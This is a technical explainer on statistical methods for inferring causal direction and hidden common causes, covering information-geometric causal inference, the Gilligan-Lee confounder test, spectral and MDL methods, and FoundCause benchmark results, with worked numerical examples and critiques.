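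A flat stretch of f squeezes many values of X into a narrow range of Y. The density of Y at f(x) is p(x)/f′(x), so it is high where f is flat, which is also where g is steep. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls this a "footprint" of the slope in the effect's density. If Y caused X, the match between Y's density and g's slope would have to be a coincidence.

The rule is therefore to infer that X causes Y if C(X → Y) is negative, and that Y causes X if it is positive.

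### An example with two slopes

Let X be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let f have slope 0.5 on the left half and 1.5 on the right half:

| | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Range of X | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Range of Y | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Share of the data | 50% | 50% |
| Slope of f | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slope of the inverse, g | 2 | 0.67 |
| Density of X | 1 | 1 |
| Density of Y | 2 | 0.67 |

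Using natural logarithms, the average log slope of f over the data is

C(X → Y) = 0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 1.5 ≈ −0.14,

so the rule gives the right answer, that X causes Y.

In the other direction, the average log slope of g over the data is +0.14. If Y were the cause and the postulate held, this should equal the average over the whole Y interval, which is 0.25 × log 2 + 0.75 × log 0.67, or about −0.13. The two averages differ because half of the data lie in the lowest quarter of the Y range, where g is steep.

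### Where the geometry comes in

The name of the method comes from another way of writing the postulate. Relative entropy,

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx,

measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't an ordinary distance, since D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ, but in some respects it behaves like a squared distance. Information geometry is the study of probability distributions as points in a space with measures of this kind.

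A variable's relative entropy from the uniform distribution shows how irregular it is. For a function, one can feed in a uniform input and measure how irregular the output is. Daniušis and colleagues show that the postulate is equivalent to

irregularity of Y = irregularity of X + irregularity of f.

This has the same form as Pythagoras's theorem, which holds only when two sides of a triangle meet at a right angle. Here, one of these sides depends only on the distribution of X and the other only on f, and the postulate makes them orthogonal (at right angles).

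In the two-slope example, X is uniform, so its irregularity is 0. The irregularity of f is 0.14, and the two add up to the irregularity of Y, which is also 0.14. If Y were the cause, the irregularities of Y and g, 0.14 and 0.13, would have to add up to that of X, which is 0. They can't, because irregularity is a relative entropy and so is never negative.

### When is the postulate plausible?

X does not have to be uniform for the postulate to hold. In the two-slope example, only the split of the data between the two halves of the interval matters. The postulate holds exactly when half of the data fall in each half, however unevenly they lie within it. With enough of the data in the steep half, the rule would give the wrong answer.

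The postulate is safer when f has many independent features. *Information-geometric approach to inferring causal directions* (Janzing, Mooij and colleagues, 2012) considers a function built from many short stretches, each with a randomly drawn log slope. If the data spread over n stretches, the two sides of the postulate typically differ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The paper warns that the postulate can fail badly if somebody designed the input to suit the function, or if a system adapted its input over time.

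Simulations by Daniušis and colleagues show how much the complexity of f matters. They combined five input distributions with five increasing functions, without noise, and tested each combination 100 times on samples of 1,000 points. Four of the functions were simple powers and roots, and with these the rule was right every time for 16 combinations and wrong every time for the other four. One of the failures combined the square root, which is steepest near 0, with an input concentrated near 0. The fifth function was a random curve with several bends, and the rule was right in 85% to 100% of tests for each of the five inputs.

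*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives a more intuitive argument for the postulate. Since the average slope is 1, the slope can exceed 10 on at most a tenth of the interval. In general, the log slope can exceed c on at most a fraction e^(−c) of the interval. The same bound applies to the sum of the log slopes at all the points in a sample.

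In the two-slope example, the log slopes of g for a sample of 100 points add up to about 14. Fewer than one in a million of all the ways to place 100 points on the Y axis would give such a high total. If Y were the cause, its values would be extremely untypical for g. The values of X are not untypical for f in this sense, because there is no such limit on how much of the interval can have a slope below 1. The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of such a high total if the values of Y were drawn uniformly, not the probability that the inference is wrong.

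The same paper shows that the rule is equivalent to comparing two models of how the data arose, one for each causal direction. In each model, somebody picks an increasing function at random and then picks values of the cause uniformly at random. The rule favours the model that makes the data more likely, which is roughly the one in which more functions fit. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) derives the rule similarly from a causal version of the principle that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. These derivations clarify what the rule means, but they also show how much it depends on what one considers a typical input.

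### Estimating the score from data

In practice, the analyst has a sample of m points and does not know f or the densities. Janzing and colleagues give two ways to estimate the score. Both start by rescaling X and Y so that each ranges from 0 to 1.

The slope-based estimator sorts the points by their X values and averages the log slopes between neighbours:

Ĉ(X → Y) = 1/(m − 1) × Σ log |(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)|.

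Five evenly spaced points from the two-slope example have Y values of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. The slopes between neighbours are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so the estimate is again −0.14.

The other estimator uses differential entropy, H(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. For a variable between 0 and 1, entropy has its maximum, 0, when the distribution is uniform, and falls as the values become more concentrated. The score C(X → Y) equals H(Y) − H(X), so the variable with the higher entropy is taken as the cause. One can estimate each entropy by averaging the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring values and adding a constant that depends only on the sample size.

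The two estimators give identical results without noise, because sorting the points by X also sorts them by Y. Noise can make them differ. As the sample grows, neighbouring X values get closer together, but the noise keeps their Y values apart, so the estimated slopes grow without limit. Janzing and colleagues therefore calculate the slope-based score separately in each direction and choose the direction with the lower score.

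The entropy-based rule uses only the separate distributions of X and Y, so shuffling the Y values among the data points would destroy the relationship without changing the answer. This does no harm in the noiseless case, where the two distributions are enough to determine an increasing f. With noise, it means the rule ignores how X and Y are related.

### The choice of reference

Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 makes the uniform distribution the reference. This suits a variable with fixed limits, such as a percentage. If a variable has no fixed limits, one outlier can change the whole scale, so a Gaussian may be a better reference. The analyst then rescales X and Y to variance 1 and applies the same formulas. In both cases, the analyst infers that the cause is the variable whose distribution is closer to the reference.

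The two references can give opposite answers. Their scores are related by

C(Gaussian) = C(uniform) + log σ_X − log σ_Y,

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of X and Y on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose we rearrange the two-slope example so that f has slope 0.5 in the middle half of the interval and 1.5 in the two outer quarters. X is still uniform, so the score with a uniform reference is still −0.14. But the values of Y now gather around the middle, and their standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.29 for X. This adds 0.19 to the score, which becomes about +0.04, and the rule now wrongly indicates that Y causes X. The flat middle of the curve has turned a uniform input into an output that looks more like a Gaussian.

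Daniušis and colleagues found such disagreements surprisingly rare in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues say that the analyst has to choose the reference in advance, as an assumption, and that the problem is not well defined without it. They offer no general way to choose it.

### How well does it work?

Janzing and colleagues tested IGCI on networks of simulated variables. Each network had 20 independent variables and 50 more computed from earlier ones using functions such as polynomials, roots, products and quotients. They added Gaussian noise to about half of the functions. They then took about 2,000 deterministic pairs and 3,000 noisy ones from these networks, with 200 data points per pair. They also tried having IGCI give an answer only when its scores for the two directions differed by more than a threshold.

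On the deterministic pairs, accuracy rose with the threshold and approached 100% at high thresholds. The Gaussian reference did slightly better than the uniform one. On the noisy pairs, accuracy with the uniform reference was 70% without a threshold and 85% with a high one. With the Gaussian reference, it was near 50% without a threshold, no better than guessing, and reached 70% only when the threshold excluded more than four-fifths of the pairs. The slope-based and entropy-based estimators performed similarly.

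The postulate itself was also tested on 1,575 deterministic pairs with increasing functions. The covariance between density and log slope was usually between −1 and 1 in the causal direction, but reached as high as 5 in the other direction.

Daniušis and colleagues prove that the entropy-based rule still gives the right answer if the noise is below a limit that depends on how far apart the two entropies are. However, the rule with a Gaussian reference gives the wrong answer when the relationship is linear with Gaussian noise, because the noise makes the effect more Gaussian than the cause, and the rule then picks the effect as the cause. An additive-noise model can handle this case if the cause is not Gaussian. Without noise, a linear relationship gives a score of exactly zero, because rescaling makes X and Y identical.

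Janzing and colleagues also tested four versions of IGCI on 70 real pairs with a known cause. The versions identified the cause in 69% to 75% of the pairs, give or take 7 points, which surprised the researchers because the data were so noisy. IGCI did less well when Mooij and colleagues tested it on their larger collection. The original versions were still better than chance, but with a uniform reference their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of only a billionth of the data's own. Rounding probably explains this drop. Rounded measurements contain many repeated values, which the estimators skip, but the added noise separates these values by tiny gaps whose logarithms are large and negative. Mooij and colleagues also found that many real relationships were too close to linear for IGCI, and said that its success on the real pairs "remains somewhat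 of a mystery".

The choice of reference still makes a large difference in more recent tests. Daniušis (2026), in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*, compared 11 methods on 12 mostly synthetic sets of pairs. IGCI's average accuracy was 45% with a uniform reference and 75% with a Gaussian one. On 99 real pairs, the uniform reference did better, with 66% accuracy against 61%. Across the 12 sets, the Gaussian version's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with that of a simple control rule that looked at each variable separately. Its good results on some of these sets may therefore reflect how researchers generate the artificial data more than any relationship between cause and effect.

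### The missing third answer

The original method assumes that one variable causes the other and that they have no common cause. It always outputs one of the two directions, except in the rare case where the score is exactly zero, so it cannot detect a common cause by itself.

Suppose a hidden variable T is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and determines both X and Y. X rises with slope 0.5 on the left half of T's range and 1.5 on the right half, while Y rises with slopes 0.25 and 1.75. Neither variable influences the other, but each can be calculated exactly from the other, so the data look like a noiseless causal relationship. The entropy of X is −0.14 and the entropy of Y is −0.41, which gives C(X → Y) = −0.27. The rule would indicate that X causes Y, with a score almost twice as far from zero as in the first example, where X really was the cause. Raising the threshold would not help, because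 it would exclude the true causal pair before this one.

Researchers have since extended IGCI to look for common causes, but many newer methods for finding causal direction still assume there are none. Brogueira and Figueiredo make this assumption, and so does Daniušis.

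## Can a test of causal direction also detect a hidden common cause?

IGCI always outputs A or B as the cause, even when an unmeasured variable causes both. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues devised a way to add a third possible output, a hidden common cause, to IGCI or any other test of causal direction. Their method constructs a candidate for the hidden cause, called T, then tests the causal direction between T and A and between T and B.

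Que, Matsushima and Yamanishi (2026) point out in *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* that a search for a hidden variable T that accounts for the dependence between A and B always has a trivial solution. If T is A itself, then A and B are independent once we know T, whether or not a real common cause exists. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore find the T that best fits the data and then check whether it is just A or B relabelled.

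### The method step by step

1. Fit a curve through the points (A, B) on a scatter plot and record each point's position along it. This position is T.
2. Run the direction test on T and A, and again on T and B.
3. If there is a clear arrow from T to B but the link between T and A is undecided, infer that A causes B.
4. If there is a clear arrow from T to A but the link between T and B is undecided, infer that B causes A.
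5. If there are clear arrows from T to both A and B, infer a hidden common cause.

The direction test gives each direction of a link a score, v, and favours the direction with the lower score. If the two scores differ by less than a small threshold, the link is undecided.

If A causes B, we should expect the test to leave the link between T and A undecided. The noise-free curve then gives B as a function of A, so A already describes each point's position and T is just A renamed. The equation A = T holds equally well in both directions, so a direction test cannot tell them apart. IGCI gives a score of zero because T and A are identical after rescaling. The link between T and B is not ambiguous, because an arrow from B to T would make T depend on the noise in B, and the model requires T and that noise to be independent.

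The first step works only if the noise is weak. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues show that the points at each value of T average out to the curve if the noise is small enough for its effect on B to be roughly proportional to its size. They find the curve with Isomap, an algorithm that estimates the distance between points along a curve by adding up the short distances between neighbouring points.

### Combining the two links into one score

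To carry out steps 3 to 5, the researchers measure how decisive the test is for each link:

d_A = |v(T → A) − v(A → T)| and d_B = |v(T → B) − v(B → T)|.

They then calculate

Δ = |d_A − d_B| / max(d_A, d_B),

which is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller gap to the larger. If one link is undecided, its gap is near zero and Δ is near 1, which suggests direct causation. If both links are clear, the researchers expect the gaps to be closer in size and Δ to be lower.

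In the earlier two-slope example for IGCI, A is the cause and B is the effect. If T equals A, then d_A is 0. The IGCI scores between T and B are −0.14 and +0.14, so d_B is about 0.29 and Δ is exactly 1.

One value of Δ could be a fluke of the sample, so the researchers calculate it on 25 random subsamples, each containing 95% of the data, and take the mean and variance. They expect a low variance under direct causation, because one gap stays near zero in every subsample. With a common cause, both gaps can vary. The thresholds for the modified version of IGCI are:

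| Mean of Δ | Low variance | High variance | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Direct causation | Failure | 0.02 |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Direct causation | Common cause | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | Direct causation | Common cause | 0.01 |
| Below 0.25 | Failure | Common cause | 0.01 |

If the verdict is direct causation, the original direction test, applied to A and B, determines which of them is the cause.

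Gilligan-Lee and colleagues set these thresholds by hand. They simulated data with direct causation and chose values that roughly reproduced the accuracy of the original direction test. They call this "somewhat ad-hoc" and advise setting thresholds on data that has known causes and is similar to the data of interest.

The table departs from the reasoning behind the method. Whenever there is a verdict, low variance means direct causation and high variance means a common cause. The mean only shifts the variance threshold and rules out two extremes. With a mean of 0.3, the smaller gap is typically about 70% of the larger one, which looks like two clear arrows, but the verdict is still direct causation if the variance is low.

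Because the test relies on the variance of Δ, its verdict also depends on sample size. Subsamples of a large data set usually give more similar results than subsamples of a small one, so the variance tends to fall as data accumulate. If the thresholds are fixed, a pair with a common cause could move from the right-hand verdict to the left-hand one just because somebody collected more data.

### Two clear arrows of unequal strength

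The score can fail even when T is exactly right. In the earlier example of a common cause without noise, IGCI finds an arrow from T to each variable, with gaps of 0.29 for A (then called X) and 0.83 for B (then called Y). Step 5 classifies this as a common cause. But Δ is 1 − 0.29/0.83, or 0.65, and without noise it would hardly change between subsamples, so the thresholds wrongly classify the example as direct causation.

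In practice, T would not be exactly right either, because Isomap measures distance along the curve. This distance grows faster where the curve is steep, so even when A causes B, T is usually a nonlinear function of A. In the two-slope example, this reduces Δ from 1 to about 0.75. In the common-cause example, it reduces Δ from 0.65 to 0.51 and reverses one of the arrows, so that A appears to cause T. Δ doesn't show the reversal because it uses only the sizes of the gaps.

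### Results on simulated data

The researchers applied their method to IGCI and to KCDC (Kernel Conditional Deviance for Causal Inference), a direction test from 2018. For each value of the proposed cause, KCDC summarises the distribution of the effect as a single number. It then selects the direction in which this number varies less.

For most settings, they simulated 100 data sets of 250 points. The noise was normal, uniform or exponential, and it entered the equations by addition, by multiplication or in more complicated ways. The table shows the range of accuracies across settings:

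| Simulated data | Modified IGCI | Modified KCDC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causation, five sets of equations | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| Direct causation, a sixth set | 29–99% | 97–100% |
| Common cause, additive or multiplicative noise | 93–100% | 94–100% |
| Common cause, complex noise or random functions | 91–95% | 89–93% |

In the sixth set, with normal noise, modified IGCI was right in 29% of cases and plain IGCI in only 31%. With uniform noise, modified IGCI was right in 57% of cases and plain IGCI in 100%, so the modification caused the errors there.

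The high scores for direct causation are partly due to tuning, since the researchers had chosen the thresholds on similar simulations. The common-cause scores are better evidence, because the researchers used no common-cause data to set the thresholds. These scores show that Δ can separate the two structures in at least some conditions, even though neither of the original tests could detect a common cause.

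But those conditions were favourable. In several of the additive simulations, a variable contained T⁶, where T was normally distributed with variance 1. T⁶ has a standard deviation of about 100, and the normal noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the curve was easy to find. Every simulated pair was also either purely causal or purely confounded. The method has no category for a pair in which A causes B and a hidden variable influences both.

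Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested modified IGCI under much stronger noise by adding a term λe^(eⁿ), where n is normally distributed and λ sets the strength. At λ = 1, the method was right for 62% of the common-cause data sets and 46% of the direct ones. The researchers describe its accuracy as "quite resilient".

The 62% is hard to interpret as successful detection, because A and B must have been almost unrelated in those data sets. A was sin(3T) plus noise, and B was log(T + 10) plus noise of the same kind. The sine stays between −1 and 1, and the logarithm typically varies by only about 0.1, while the noise had a median of 2.7 and exceeded 1,600 for about 2% of points. The noise terms were independent and overwhelmed T's contribution, yet the method still reported a common cause most of the time. It cannot report that two variables are unrelated, so an analyst should first establish that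 A and B are dependent.

### The comparison with CAN

The researchers also ran CAN, the earlier method that fits a hidden cause with additive noise. It took 300 to 500 times as long as their own method on a data set of 250 points, so they tried only 10 data sets per setting. To save time, they also dropped CAN's requirement that the two noise terms be independent of each other.

CAN often failed to find a model that passed the remaining independence tests, even when the noise was additive, as it assumes. It found one for 36 of 60 data sets with direct causation and classified between 33% and 66% of these correctly, depending on the setting. It found one for only 9 of 60 data sets with a common cause and classified 7 of these correctly. With other kinds of noise, CAN never found a model. That is the correct outcome, because no CAN model describes such data, but it doesn't tell the analyst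 whether there is a common cause.

These results show that CAN is difficult to use in practice, though they depend on the thresholds the researchers chose. Janzing and colleagues had inferred direct causation only if one noise variance was far smaller than the other. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues inferred that A causes B if the ratio of A's noise variance to B's was 0.65 or less, that B causes A if it was 1.65 or more, and a common cause in between. Under this rule, the earlier worked example with a ratio of 0.5 counts as direct causation, although both variables contain substantial noise.

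### Results on real data

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried their method on two real pairs of variables that they believed to have a common cause. One pair was the perimeter and compactness of cell nuclei from breast tumours. They treated the diagnosis, malignant or benign, as the common cause, on the grounds that perimeter and compactness are independent among cases with the same diagnosis. Both modified tests indicated a common cause, as expected. The mean and variance of Δ were 0.308 and 0.062 for IGCI, and 0.491 and 0.081 for KCDC, well within the common-cause regions for each test.

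However, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) defines compactness as perimeter²/area − 1, so compactness is calculated from the perimeter. If a nucleus had the same area but a 10% longer perimeter, its perimeter²/area would be 21% higher, whatever the diagnosis. The diagnosis may well contribute to the dependence, but this pair is probably not purely confounded.

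The other example concerns 392 cars, whose fuel economy in miles per gallon is correlated with their acceleration. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues name the model year as the common cause, and say they checked this with a test of conditional independence. But the year seems to explain only part of the correlation, based on the figures in Carnegie Mellon University's *Homework 01 Solutions* (2022), which uses the same data. Fuel economy has a correlation of 0.42 with acceleration and 0.58 with model year, while acceleration and model year have a correlation of 0.29. If the year were the only link and all the relationships were linear, the correlation between fuel economy and acceleration would be 0.58 × 0.29, or about 0.17. After adjusting for the year, a correlation of about 0.33 remains.

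The same data include better candidates for a common cause than the model year. Mooij and colleagues treat engine displacement, horsepower and weight as causes of both fuel economy and acceleration. A result of "common cause" could therefore be correct even though the model year explains less than half of the correlation.

Modified KCDC indicated a common cause, with a mean of 0.639 and a variance of 0.086. Modified IGCI had a mean of 0.124 and a variance of 0.00062, a result the researchers class as a failure in their appendix. In the main text, they acknowledge that such a low variance is generally inconsistent with a common cause, but conclude that the result could still be interpreted as one.

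The researchers had also counted a failure as a success at detecting direct causation. The 2019 version of the paper includes data on schoolchildren, in which a family's socioeconomic status is supposed to cause the child's score on a language test. Modified IGCI had a mean of 0.022 and a variance of 0.00000054, in the same failure region as the cars. The researchers inferred direct causation because the variance was extremely low. They point to the large difference between this variance and the one for the cars, but both are far below the dividing line of 0.01, and in each case they reached the answer they expected. By the published thresholds, modified IGCI has one success on real common causes, and the ground truth for that case is questionable.

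### Why there is no guarantee

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that their method can identify the causal structure if the noise is weak and the original direction test is reliable. However, they show only that an algorithm can find the curve when the noise is weak, not that Δ will then fall on the right side of the thresholds. They call the method a heuristic, and no identifiability theorem supports it.

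Weak noise also makes a hidden common cause harder to tell from direct causation. In the noiseless common-cause example, a model in which A causes B would produce the same data, with the same curve and the same candidate T. Only an assumption about how the points should be distributed along the curve can separate the two models. CAN avoids this problem by checking for noise in both variables, whereas the new method uses such noise only indirectly, through its effect on Δ.

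A link can also be undecided for reasons unrelated to renaming. IGCI cannot find a direction in a linear relationship. If a common cause influences A linearly and B nonlinearly, the link between T and A will therefore be undecided, and the method will tend to infer that A causes B. The researchers acknowledge that a weakness in the direction test can look like an undecided link, but say this rarely seemed to happen in their experiments. Few of their simulated relationships were close to linear.

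Que and colleagues interpret indecision in almost the opposite way. They test the direction between A and B directly, and treat an undecided result as a possible sign of a hidden common cause. This avoids constructing T, but they too describe the sign as heuristic. It worked well in simulations with curved relationships and no other measured causes of A and B, with an AUC of at least 0.94. With linear relationships, the AUC was between 0.27 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Their theory also suggests that the sign is clearest when the common cause affects A and B in similar ways. In the noiseless common-cause example, where the two effects differ, IGCI finds a clear direction between A and B, so this approach would also miss the common cause.

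Gilligan-Lee and colleagues leave open how to learn T when the noise is stronger. Without a solution, their method applies only to pairs whose points lie close to a curve.

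## What other tests for a hidden common cause exist, and how accurate are they?

Methods that fit a curve suit a hidden common cause that varies smoothly. But a hidden common cause may also take only a few values, such as whether or not a plant carries a certain gene variant. *Detecting low-complexity unobserved causes* (Janzing, Sgouritsa and colleagues, 2012) presents a test for such cases. Other researchers have looked for signs of a hidden cause in the regression coefficients of many predictors, or in how briefly a model can describe the data.

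### A hidden variable with few values

Suppose that a hidden variable Z is either 0 or 1, and that all of the dependence between X and Y passes through it. The distribution of Y at each value x is then

P(Y | x) = P(Z = 0 | x) P(Y | Z = 0) + P(Z = 1 | x) P(Y | Z = 1).

Every P(Y | x) is a mixture of the same two distributions, and only the proportions depend on x. Here is an example in which X has three values and Y can be low, medium or high:

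| | Chance that Z = 1 | Low Y | Medium Y | High Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 (hidden) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| X = 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| X = 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Z = 1 (hidden) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An analyst sees only the probabilities of Y in the three middle rows. The row for X = 2 is exactly the average of the rows for X = 1 and X = 3. If X influenced Y directly, there would usually be no reason for one distribution to be the average of the other two, so Janzing and colleagues treat this pattern as a strong hint that the dependence passes through a simpler variable.

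The analyst can also recover the hidden rows. Moving up the table from X = 2 to X = 1 raises the probability of a low Y by 0.20 and lowers the probabilities of a medium Y by 0.05 and a high Y by 0.15. Another step of the same size gives the row for Z = 0, and any further step would make the probability of a high Y negative. Moving down the table gives the row for Z = 1 in the same way. This works because each value of Z rules out a value of Y that the other allows. Janzing and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the distribution of X and Y determines the whole model, except for which value of Z is labelled 0 and which is labelled 1.

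If X has only two values, the two distributions of Y always lie on a line, so the test has to rely on how far the line extends. Janzing and colleagues call P(Y | X) pairwise pure if the line through any two of the distributions cannot go beyond either of them without making some probability negative. This holds if, for every two values of X, the ratio of the two probabilities of Y gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. In the table, the ratio of the X = 1 row to the X = 3 row never falls below 0.15/0.45, or a third, so P(Y | X) is not pure. If instead Y = f(X) + N, with Gaussian noise and a one-to-one f, the ratio does approach zero at extreme values of Y, and P(Y | X) is pure.

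Purity is some evidence for a direct link, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because P(Y | X) can still be pure when X influences Y and a hidden variable influences both. Impurity doesn't rule out a direct link either, because heavy-tailed noise, for example, can make P(Y | X) impure even when X causes Y directly.

The test also cannot separate a common cause from an intermediate step. The mixture formula requires only that X and Y are independent given Z, which is true if Z causes both X and Y, but also if X causes Z and Z causes Y. For example, X might be the dose of a drug, Z whether it clears an infection, and Y how long the patient stays in hospital. Changing the dose would then change the length of the stay, even though all of the dependence passes through a binary variable. An analyst needs outside knowledge to choose between the two explanations. In genetics, Janzing and colleagues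 think a simple hidden variable is more likely to be a neighbouring gene variant than a step between the measured variant and the trait.

The researchers tried the test on genetic data from 1,200 samples of thale cress, a small plant often used in research. The gene variants were real, but the traits were simulated, so the researchers knew which variant influenced each trait. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a variant next to the true cause often correlated strongly with the trait too. Purity separated the causes from their neighbours, whereas correlation did not. In another simulation, the test failed when the non-causal variant was an exact copy of the cause, as any test would. The simulated traits had additive noise of a kind that suits the test, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on real traits.

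### Many predictors in a linear model

Additive-noise methods cannot find a direction in linear relationships with Gaussian noise. But if there are many possible causes of one outcome, their regression coefficients may still contain a trace of a hidden common cause. Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, use the model

**X** = **b**Z + **E** and Y = **a** · **X** + cZ + F,

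where **X** is a list of d predictors, Z is a single hidden common cause, and **E** and F are noise. The vector **a** contains the true effects of the predictors on Y. An ordinary regression of Y on the predictors instead estimates

**â** = **a** + cΣ⁻¹**b**,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors. The second term is the error due to confounding.

The covariance matrix Σ has d principal directions. The first is the combination of predictors that varies most, the second is the combination that varies most at right angles to the first, and so on. Janzing and Schölkopf assume that the vector of true effects, **a**, has no special orientation relative to these directions. If d is large, about 1/d of the squared length of **a** should lie along each direction. Confounding disturbs this even pattern because **b** affects both **â** and Σ.

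Suppose there are ten predictors, each equal to Z plus its own noise, and Y is also Z plus its own noise, where Z and every noise term have variance 1. None of the predictors influences Y, but a regression gives each of them a coefficient of 1/11. The vector of these ten equal coefficients points exactly along the first principal direction, because Z makes all the predictors rise and fall together. Without confounding, only about a tenth of the vector's squared length should lie along that direction. Confounding can also tilt the coefficients in other ways, and often shifts weight towards the directions in which the predictors vary least.

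The method finds the mixture of an even pattern and a confounded pattern that best matches the regression. It reports β, the confounded pattern's share of that mixture, which ranges from 0 (no confounding) to 1 (pure confounding). The result depends heavily on the assumption about orientation. In the example, ten real effects of 1/11 each would produce the same covariances without any confounding.

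To test the method, Janzing and Schölkopf built a device whose causal structure they knew. A laptop screen displayed a webcam image reduced to nine pixels, and a sensor in front of the screen measured the light. A random voltage controlled two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the sensor, and so acted as a common cause. In a version without confounding, the estimate of β was 0, which was correct. In a purely confounded version, where the screen's light could not reach the sensor, the estimate was 0.68, while the value calculated from the recorded voltage was 0.998.

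The researchers also found that the method underestimated confounding when the image influenced the sensor and the lamps influenced both. They think this is because the pixels tend to brighten together and each one adds to the light at the sensor. The true effects then point closer to the first principal direction, which offsets the shift that confounding causes. They expect the same problem in many other settings, because predictors often correlate positively with each other and have positive effects on the outcome.

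Janzing and Schölkopf also analysed taste scores for red wine, using 11 chemical measurements as predictors. The confounding estimate was 0 with all 11 and rose to 0.55 when they removed alcohol, which had by far the strongest association with taste. The rise is expected if alcohol affects taste and is correlated with the other ingredients. But removing any other single predictor left the estimate at 0, so the method may miss weaker confounding. The researchers had also rescaled the predictors to equal variance, which they say conflicts with the theory behind the method.

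The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with five predictors, the true and estimated values of β had a correlation between 0.65 and 0.8. More predictors improved the estimates only when the sample was large enough, and the researchers advise against using more than about ten predictors with fewer than 1,000 data points.

### Which model gives the shorter description?

The true causal model should allow the shortest description of the data, according to a principle that IGCI also draws on. *We Are Not Your Real Parents* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2019) applies this principle to hidden common causes. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description, cannot be computed, so the paper instead uses minimum description length (MDL), which measures how briefly a chosen class of models can encode the data. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode,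 so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A class of models that makes the observed data more probable therefore gives a shorter description.

Their method, CoCa (Confounded or Causal), compares two classes:

- In the causal class, the predictors are independent Gaussian variables, and Y is a weighted sum of them plus noise.
- In the confounded class, the predictors and Y are all weighted sums of hidden variables plus noise, and no predictor influences Y.

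For each class, CoCa averages the probability of the data over the possible weights and hidden values, then converts this average into a description length. The averaging penalises flexibility, because a class that could fit almost any data set cannot give any one of them a very high probability. It also removes the trivial solution in which the hidden variable is just a copy of X. CoCa picks the class with the shorter description, and its confidence is the difference between the two lengths divided by the longer one.

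If the true model belongs to only one of the classes, CoCa will choose correctly given enough data. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken tested it on simulated data with various numbers of predictors and hidden variables. They ranked its decisions by confidence and averaged its accuracy over the top 1%, the top 2% and so on. This average was between 0.75 and 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. CoCa was more accurate than the spectral method on the decisions where each was most confident, but the two were almost equally accurate overall. CoCa's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers replaced the Gaussian distributions with others, including skewed ones.

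These simulations made the task easier than it would often be in practice. The predictors were independent of one another in the causal data, but the hidden variables made them correlated in the confounded data. A method could therefore tell the two apart without considering Y. Real predictors are often correlated for other reasons, and CoCa's causal class does not allow for such correlations, so they may make CoCa more likely to report a hidden common cause.

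This clue is missing when there is only one predictor, and CoCa did worse in that case. Its accuracy was significantly better than chance only for the 75% of decisions in which it was most confident. The same was true for pairs of variables from simulated gene networks, which have strongly nonlinear relationships, although CoCa was highly accurate on the 25% of these pairs where it was most confident. If both variables are Gaussian, a hidden common cause and direct causation can produce the same distributions, so CoCa can tell them apart only by its assumptions about typical weights and variances.

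### How accurate were the methods in 2026?

A harder task is to find which pairs of variables share a hidden common cause in a table with dozens of variables. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network of the same name to do this. The network learned to predict causes from data by training on simulated data sets whose causes were known. For each pair of variables, it estimates the probability of a direct link in each direction and, separately, the probability of a hidden common cause, so it can in principle recognise a pair that has both.

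The researchers measured accuracy by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are confounded, and recall is the share of confounded pairs that the method flags. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score is 1 if a method flags all the confounded pairs and no others, and low if either precision or recall is low. On simulated data like its training data, FoundCause found about a quarter of the 1,039 confounded pairs (a recall of 0.246), and more than 60% of its flags were wrong (a precision of 0.379), so its F1 was 0.299.

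Blöbaum and colleagues compared it with two rivals. Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm from the 1990s, looks for patterns of conditional independence among the variables. CDFM is another neural network trained on simulated data. The F1 scores were:

| Data | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations like FoundCause's training data | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five partly simulated networks, with influential variables hidden | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
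| 14 benchmark data sets, with random variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

In the second and third tests, the researchers removed about 15% of the variables from each data set, so they knew which pairs had lost a common cause. In the second test, FoundCause was no longer ahead of FCI, which flagged only 14% of the confounded pairs. But 48% of the pairs FCI flagged were confounded, compared with about 19% of all pairs in the average network.

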